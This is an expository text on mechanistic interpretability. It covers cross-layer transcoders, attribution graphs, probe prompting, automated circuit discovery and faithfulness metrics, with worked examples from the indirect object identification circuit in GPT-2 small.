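Building a graph requires a transcoder, the sparse stand-in for an MLP block that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Anthropic's variant, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

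$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the MLP block. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both approximation errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

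The researcher then builds a local replacement model for the prompt under study. This model replaces the MLP blocks with the transcoder, adds error terms for the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output, and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the prompt.

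With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's effect on another's input is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 2 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin". The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

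Software then removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. A person reads text that activates each remaining feature, looks at which tokens it promotes, and combines similar features into named groups, which Anthropic calls supernodes. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". A more direct path also leads from Dallas to Austin.

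These names are hypotheses, for the same reasons as other descriptions based on top examples. Ameisen and colleagues report many labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature's response to every two-digit addition. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A name can also make a group of features seem more uniform than it is. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so "say during" would have to name a group whose members vary from prompt to prompt.

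### Suppressing and swapping groups

Lindsey and colleagues settled on the features' labels and groups before testing them on the original model. They suppressed a group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. If the labels are right, suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital", which is what happened. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed in ways that fit the labels. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and gave completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

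They then built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" group had been. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much like activation patching between two prompts, except that the researchers changed only the features they had labelled.

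The swap is the more demanding test because the label predicts one particular answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the swap is partly independent of the transcoder. The transcoder supplies the features, but the original model produces the answer, so a transcoder that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

The measured effects on other features are weaker evidence. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Because they changed whole groups of features, one or two mislabelled features could easily go unnoticed. The answer "Sacramento" also doesn't show that the model always goes through the state, since the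 more direct path could operate alongside it.

### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads move between positions, but not why they attend to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to that prediction. The graph doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt".

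A graph of an IOI prompt would have the same problem. It could link "Mary" to the answer but would miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' attention. Franco and colleagues do cover attention when they trace single IOI prompts.

Error terms can hide just as much. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the model's answer depends on something having switched one off. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

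How closely the transcoder imitates the model is a separate question from whether its features are labeled correctly. Without error terms or fixed attention, the best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original got all of these prompts right but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

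*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same output. The penalty on active features can encourage this. If this happens in Haiku, it casts more doubt on the direct path from Dallas to Austin than on the step through Texas, because this kind of error removes intermediate steps.

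### Probe prompting

Labelling one graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automate this work with targeted prompts. They apply the method to Gemma 2 2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features.

The method first has a language model pick out the main concepts in the original prompt and write four or five short probes about them. The probes have a similar sentence structure but different content. The probes for the Dallas prompt include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

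The researchers measure the activation of every feature in the graph on every probe. They record the token on which a feature's activation peaks, how many tokens activate the feature, and how its response to the probe compares with its response to the original prompt. They combine these measurements into a summary of the feature's behaviour, which they call a Cross-Prompt Activation Signature.

One feature in layer 20 shows why several probes help. It fires only on "is" in the original prompt, but the probes show that it doesn't simply detect that word. It doesn't fire on "is" before "Dallas" or "Texas", but it does before "Austin", and it fires most strongly on "the" before "capital city". Birardi and Paulo label it "Say (capital)", which could mean that it promotes either the word "capital" or the name of a capital. Its firing before "Austin" suggests that it isn't limited to the word "capital".

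Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles.

| Role | Response across the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word | Texas |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper, for a feature that fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Active across much of each probe, with no clear peak | (capital) related |
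| Say X | Peaks on function words near X, in later layers | Say (Austin) |

If a feature peaks on a function word, the program searches up to seven tokens away for a content word to name the feature after. It looks forward from "is" and backward from "of". In the 2025 version of the rules, a "Say X" feature had to peak on function words in at least half of the probes, do so consistently, and be in layer 7 or later. Changing any of the four main thresholds in the 2026 version by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The program groups features that have the same role and name, and in the Dallas graph it put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

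### The entity swaps

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups on four kinds of question, which asked for a state capital, the author who created a character, the founder of the company behind a product, or the first name of a painter. Each question has three concepts that can supply features: the input (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin). To swap Dallas for Oakland, they suppressed the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplified those for Oakland, California and Sacramento. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. They let attention patterns respond to the change, which Anthropic's experiments did not.

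The conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596 swaps, while the longer version reports 44,596. Both numbers include repeated runs, since there were only 2,762 ordered pairs of entities. For each pair, the researchers tried all seven combinations of the three concepts and adjusted the amplification strength when a swap failed.

They used two main baselines. One replaced the labelled features with the same number of random features in each layer, chosen from outside the relevant groups. The other used the features with the most influence in the graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps.

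| Question | Pairs | All three concepts, fixed strength | All three concepts, adjusted strength | Best combination, adjusted strength | Random features, adjusted strength | Most influential features, adjusted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4 | 43.1 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 23.5 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
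| Paintings | 90 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Birardi and Paulo's headline figures are for the best of seven combinations of labelled features. This favours the labelled features, because the comparison used only three random sets and one set of influential features. The column for all three concepts at adjusted strength is a fairer comparison, and the labelled features still do better in every row. For paintings, though, the researchers ran the influence baseline on only 56 pairs, and even the best combination's advantage there could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

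The 0.7% success rate for random features on state capitals looks too low. The same kind of random features succeeded 4.6% of the time at fixed strength, and the best of several runs can't do worse than their average. The researchers may have counted successes differently in the two analyses. Both figures are far below the result for labelled features.

Swapping only the state, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, succeeded for 24.1% of pairs at fixed strength. Swapping both the state and the capital raised this to 43.6%, but swapping the city as well lowered it to about 31%. For books, swapping the character as well as the book and author reduced success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Features for the input seem to reflect what the model has read, and amplifying them interferes with the new answer.

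Suppression was a poor test of labels. On state capitals, suppressing labelled features removed the original answer in 92.8% of runs, but suppressing random features did so in 83.4%. For the other three kinds of question, random features removed the answer more often than labelled ones did. The disappearance of an answer is therefore weak evidence of what the suppressed features represent. Lindsey and colleagues' suppression results are more informative because they also looked at which features changed and what the model output instead.

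Some failed swaps exposed misleading labels. Amplifying "Kansas" features in a question about Vermont produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas but not its capital, so these features may represent Kansas cities more than the state. Replacing the company features for Windows with those for Oculus produced "Rift", an Oculus product, although the expected output based on the label was the company's founder.

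Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with a graph that a person had labelled. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. When the names on the human-labelled features were shuffled, the human groups succeeded for none. But the human groups needed only four amplified features on average, while the automatic groups used about 97. Many of the automatically labelled features may therefore contribute little, and we could not tell which ones from a successful swap of the whole group.

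### What changed from the 2025 version

The 2025 version of probe prompting had no such interventions. It grouped features by their responses to probes and then checked whether features in the same group responded alike. In one graph, features in a group peaked on the same token 42.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% when features were grouped by similar activations. This check was partly circular, and it couldn't show that the model used the features as their names implied.

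That version also reported an "entity swap", but used the term for changing Dallas to Oakland in the prompt and checking which features were still active. Of 39 features, 25 were. The 2026 version acknowledges that Dallas and Oakland were an unusually similar pair, at about the 93rd percentile of overlap among state capitals.

### Limits and other automatic labels

The causal results cover only short factual-recall questions, in one model with one feature dictionary. The rules also depend on a list of English function words. The rules produced incoherent groups on a French prompt until the researchers added French words.

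Other automatic methods do part of this without probe prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by which input tokens activate them and which answers they promote. It then uses language models to describe each group and scores the descriptions much as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons. On the capitals task, the automatic descriptions predicted responses to input about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). They predicted effects on the output better than human labels did (0.81 compared with 0.65).

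In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model describe each feature from text that activates it, then sort the descriptions into groups. In Gemma 2 2B, this method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing the features in these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it, even on questions the model had got wrong. The increase is better evidence for the labels, because intervening on random features often lowers an answer's probability too. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation.

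## Measuring whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, but a circuit is supposed to account for a whole task. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit through several rounds of path patching, deciding after each round what to test next. Algorithms can now do much of this search, so researchers can easily produce candidate circuits and need ways to choose between them.

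### Extracting a circuit automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). The researcher supplies prompts for the task, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts with the model's whole computational graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the edge's value with the one from the corrupted prompt and measures how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, averaged over the prompts. If the rise is less than $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

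One test of ACDC was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. It didn't always do so well, and its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it tried the edges.

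ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of patching every edge from just two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A later variant, EAP-IG (the letters stand for "integrated gradients"), takes gradients at several points between the two prompts. Both use the score

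$$\text{score}(e) = \left(a_e^{\text{corrupted}} - a_e^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a_e}\right|_{z_i}$$

where $a_e$ is the vector that edge $e$ carries and LD is the logit difference. The points $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are evenly spaced on the straight line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's, ending at the clean prompt. With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean prompt itself, and the formula gives EAP.

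Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference falls by 0.4 for each unit this number rises. The edge's score is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2, so corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. The researcher averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps the top $k$.

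A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a name mover already gives nearly all its attention to "Mary", a small change to its query may do almost nothing, while a large one would redirect its attention. EAP would then underestimate the edge's effect. Averaging gradients along the line reduces this problem. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that five points were enough to produce good circuits, although the scores still didn't closely match the true effects of patching. EAP's scores also matched poorly when Syed and colleagues checked them in a small model that completes Python function documentation ($R^2$ = 0.27). The scores are therefore more useful for ranking edges than for measuring their effects.

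Testing components one at a time can also misrank those with backups. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the IOI circuit's backup name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.74, while patching the name movers lowered it by only 0.14 because the backups compensated. When the researchers held sampled sets of later heads at their normal values, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

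Comparisons of ACDC with the gradient methods have given conflicting results. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested ACDC and EAP-IG on a simple copying task. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. Syed and colleagues had found EAP better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but they scored each method by how well its circuits matched ones people had found by hand, which they acknowledge are imperfect. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

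### Faithfulness

Researchers usually judge a circuit first by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything else. If $m(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference, $m(G)$ the full model's, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every component ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model and 2.1 for the circuit. For the empty circuit, with everything ablated, it is −3.5, because the corrupted prompts swap the names' roles. Subtracting the empty circuit's score from the other two gives a faithfulness of (2.1 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.80. Dividing 2.1 by 3.5 would have given 0.60, so it matters whether a study subtracts. Wang and colleagues did not, and they reported 87% because their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56.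 Subtracting would probably have changed little, since they ablated using sentences with three unrelated names, which should leave the empty circuit with almost no preference.

Faithfulness can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the model does, which gives a score above 1. A circuit that keeps components favouring "John" but omits those favouring "Mary" can do worse than the empty circuit, which gives a score below 0. A score of 1 can also be misleading, because the circuit may omit both helpful and harmful components whose effects cancel.

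*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the curve of faithfulness against size with two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better and faithfulness above 1 counts in a method's favour. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better and faithfulness above 1 counts against a method. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size has a CPR of 1.5, and one whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 0.5 has a CPR of 0.5, but both have a CMD of 0.5.

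The table shows results on IOI for two of the benchmark's models. Exact patching measures each edge's effect directly. The combined method averages the scores of several others. It was an entry in the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
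|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Combined method | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |

A CPR of 1.85 would imply a CMD of at least 0.85 for the same circuits, so the CPR and CMD columns must come from different selections of edges. EAP-IG did best on average in the original comparison, though the main results did not include ACDC. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their library. Exact patching did much worse than EAP-IG in the Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching was so slow that they used fewer prompts, or because the effects of single edges don't predict what happens when many are ablated together.

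Averaging an edge's scores across prompts can be a problem because the same edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others. Another entry described by Arad and colleagues addressed this by recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the prompts and discarding edges whose scores had an unstable sign.

By September 2026, a method that learns its ranking of edges through training was first on the leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average score of 5.6 across models and tasks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But an average faithfulness of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared this method with their own, using circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, and found that its higher CPR came mostly from overshooting. Its average CMD was 0.92,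 compared with 0.24 for theirs.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and also note that half of the score depends on circuits that contain at least half of the model, which are too large to explain much. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its largest circuits include nearly the whole model.

### Completeness and minimality

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful by itself, but someone who knew about only one would wrongly predict that ablating it breaks the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria for such cases.

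A circuit is complete if removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model always has about the same effect. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(G \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example with two identical circuits, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Removing it leaves that circuit with nothing, but the model still gives the right answer, so the score is large.

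A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The scores were small for ten random subsets and for each class of heads. They then built subsets one node at a time to make the score as large as possible, and it reached 3.09. With that subset removed, the circuit and the model differed by almost as much as the model's entire preference for "Mary". The subsets found this way usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Such subsets may be rare, but completeness requires a small score for every subset, so the IOI circuit is not complete.

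Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. A node $v$ passes if there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there to give redundant components a chance to matter. To test a backup head, for example, a researcher can put the name movers in $K$ and then see whether removing the backup head makes a difference. Every node in the IOI circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a lenient standard, since 1% is only about 0.04 and the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each node.

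They also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and only two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit, whose gap was 0.46. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the small circuit easily showed that the circuit was incomplete, because the model then did much better. For example, the small circuit has no backups to replace its name movers when they are removed. Selecting circuits by faithfulness and size would have favoured the small one and missed half the heads in the published explanation. The larger circuit is a better account but is also incomplete, since the search for the worst subsets gave both circuits similarly high incompleteness scores.

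### Statistical tests of six circuits

None of these criteria includes a rule for how small a gap or how large an effect should be. Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed such rules in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, using three strict statistical tests.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model prompt by prompt. If the two are equally good at the task, each should score higher than the other on about half the prompts, and the researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%. For the independence test, they ablated the circuit and checked whether what remained still did better on the prompts where the full model did better. If the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores. For the minimality test, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect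 of removing an edge from one of them. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not have a significantly larger effect than removing one of these presumably useless edges.

Researchers applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic and came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The other four included the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

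| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be an excellent approximation. For example, a circuit that scored 1% lower than the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the first two tests is limited evidence for a circuit, because it means only that the researchers found no significant difference or dependence, and they did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

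A more flexible test compared each circuit with random circuits of various sizes. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. All four are much better than chance, but the IOI and greater-than circuits include unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making it less faithful.

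Ablating the IOI and greater-than circuits changed the model's behaviour more than ablating the entire model did. This happened with resample ablation but not with zero ablation, so the size of the effect depends partly on the ablation method.

Removing a circuit can also do damage because its components serve many purposes. To allow for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task under study. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted the intended task about as much as the best methods did. On three of the five, however, the score after subtraction was negative, so the removal damaged other tasks more on average than the intended one.

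### How the method of ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders examined how much faithfulness depends on experimental choices. They identified six such choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made all six the same way.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks, separate queries, keys and values, neurons, or learned features |
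| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupting a clean run, or restoring a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The published IOI circuit specifies connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues evaluated it by ablating only heads. This kept some connections that are not in the circuit, such as those running directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the average score rose from 87% to nearly 150%. Ablating edges matches the circuit's description most closely, and the resulting circuit favours "Mary" much more strongly than the full model does. Using resample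 ablation, or ablating at every token position, lowered the scores.

The published test of the docstring circuit replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their outputs on other prompts. The circuit then gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads active only at the token positions given in the circuit's description, so the circuit seems to depend on computation at other positions. Ablating edges instead of heads made the circuit look much worse with resample ablation but better with mean ablation.

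A circuit's score also depends on how the study averages its results. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives the IOI circuit a considerably higher score. The IOI circuit also scores higher on prompts where the subject comes before the indirect object.

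Scores for individual IOI prompts vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the full model has almost no preference, because the denominator is then close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the score on a typical prompt can be far from the 87% average. Some researchers therefore look for the prompts with the worst scores as well as calculating the average.

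Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the method of ablation partly defines the task. One of the synthetic circuits calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". An edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other algorithms, they used resample ablation to find circuits but judged them against the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues corrected this mismatch and adapted the other two algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered both synthetic circuits perfectly.

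The right ablation for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small also depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences is appropriate if it only has to pick the right name. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a full description of the ablation.

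### Testing the interpretation as well as the circuit

Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not whether researchers have understood what each component does. The IOI circuit could be perfectly faithful even if researchers were wrong about what the S-inhibition heads do. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing to test the interpretation as well.

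The researcher states the hypothesized computation of each component, then replaces the component's activation with one from another prompt on which it should compute the same result. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether an input is even. Replacing its activation with one from a different even input should leave the model's output unchanged. Components that supposedly play no role can take their activations from any prompt.

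One of the swaps that Wang and colleagues used to separate the token and position signals is a small test of this kind. They swapped the S-inhibition heads' outputs between prompts with different names in the same order. If the heads sent only the position of the repeated name, the swap would not change the logit difference. It lowered the difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so the heads do not send only the position.

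A full test is much more demanding because one component can affect the output through many paths, and causal scrubbing treats each path separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

Causal scrubbing can also pass an interpretation that claims too much. If a researcher claims that a head stores the entire prompt, the only permitted swap is with an identical prompt, so the claim cannot fail. The method can show that the differences between prompts that an interpretation ignores do not matter to the model, but it cannot show that the model uses all the differences the interpretation includes.

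*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) takes a more formal approach, proposing axioms that an interpretation should approximately satisfy. It treats the interpretation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the model. Some axioms require each step's result to match what a researcher can read from the model's activations at that point. Others require the model's output to stay the same when a program step replaces the corresponding part of the model. The paper applies the axioms to a small transformer trained to decide whether simple logical formulas can be satisfied.

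Applying this to IOI would require a program that computes the name and position signals and converts them into activations that replace the S-inhibition heads' outputs. This test would be stricter than swapping real activations, which may carry useful information that the interpretation leaves out.

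## Predicting the model's mistakes from the circuit

A more direct way to test an interpretation is to use it to predict the model's mistakes. On ordinary IOI prompts, many rules give the right answer. The model could discard the repeated name, pick the name that occurs least often, or pick whoever isn't giving the drink, as a person would. All three rules lead to "Mary", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model follows. Researchers can tell the rules apart only on prompts where at least one of them gives the wrong answer.

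The procedure has four steps:

1. State the algorithm that the circuit supposedly carries out, precisely enough that someone could apply it by hand to a new prompt.
2. Look for inputs on which the algorithm gives no answer or a wrong one.
3. Write prompts of that kind, along with control prompts that change the original in a similar way but leave the algorithm's answer intact.
4. Run both the full model and the circuit on all of them.

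It is tempting to run only the full model, but the circuit's result affects the interpretation.

| Full model | Circuit alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The algorithm describes both |
| Fails | Succeeds | The circuit leaves out whatever causes the failure |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model has another way to do the task |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The algorithm describes neither |

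If a person could have guessed the prompts from the task alone, the model's failures on them are still evidence about its algorithm. But they don't show that studying the model's components revealed anything that trying out prompts would not have.

### Repeating the indirect object

The algorithm proposed for IOI discards any repeated name, so it can't produce an answer when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues made both names repeat by adding a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something. A human reader would still answer "Mary". In the control prompts, the added sentence was about John instead.

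| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence causes errors only when it repeats "Mary", so the model must rely partly on the fact that "John" is repeated and "Mary" is not. A model that picked whoever wasn't giving the drink would not make these errors.

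The results don't confirm the whole algorithm, though. A model that followed the algorithm and then guessed between the two names would be wrong half the time, with an average logit difference near zero. GPT-2 small was still right about three times in four, so something else favours "Mary". The results also fit a rule that picks the less frequent name. Under that rule, the model would have no preference when each name occurs twice, and a stronger preference for "Mary" in the control, where "John" occurs three times and "Mary" once, than with the original prompts.

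Wang and colleagues noticed that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They had built their explanation from prompts with no second "Mary", so it doesn't cover this case. They also acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. Designing the prompts requires only the idea that the model looks for a repeated name. It didn't use more specific findings, such as the S-inhibition heads' position signal being stronger than their token signal.

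### Running the circuit as well as the model

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit too. They wrote two variants of the task:

- **DoubleIO** adds "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the clause in which John gives a drink.
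- **TripleIO** adds "Mary sat on a bench" as well.

They generated 200 prompts for each variant and calculated faithfulness by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

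One extra "Mary" cut the model's logit difference by 39% here, compared with 65% in the earlier study. The two groups used different templates, so their figures shouldn't be combined. The error rates aren't comparable either. Nainani and colleagues write that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. But a logit difference of 2.1 also gives the right name 89% of the two names' combined probability, so the figure may not be the share of prompts the model got right.

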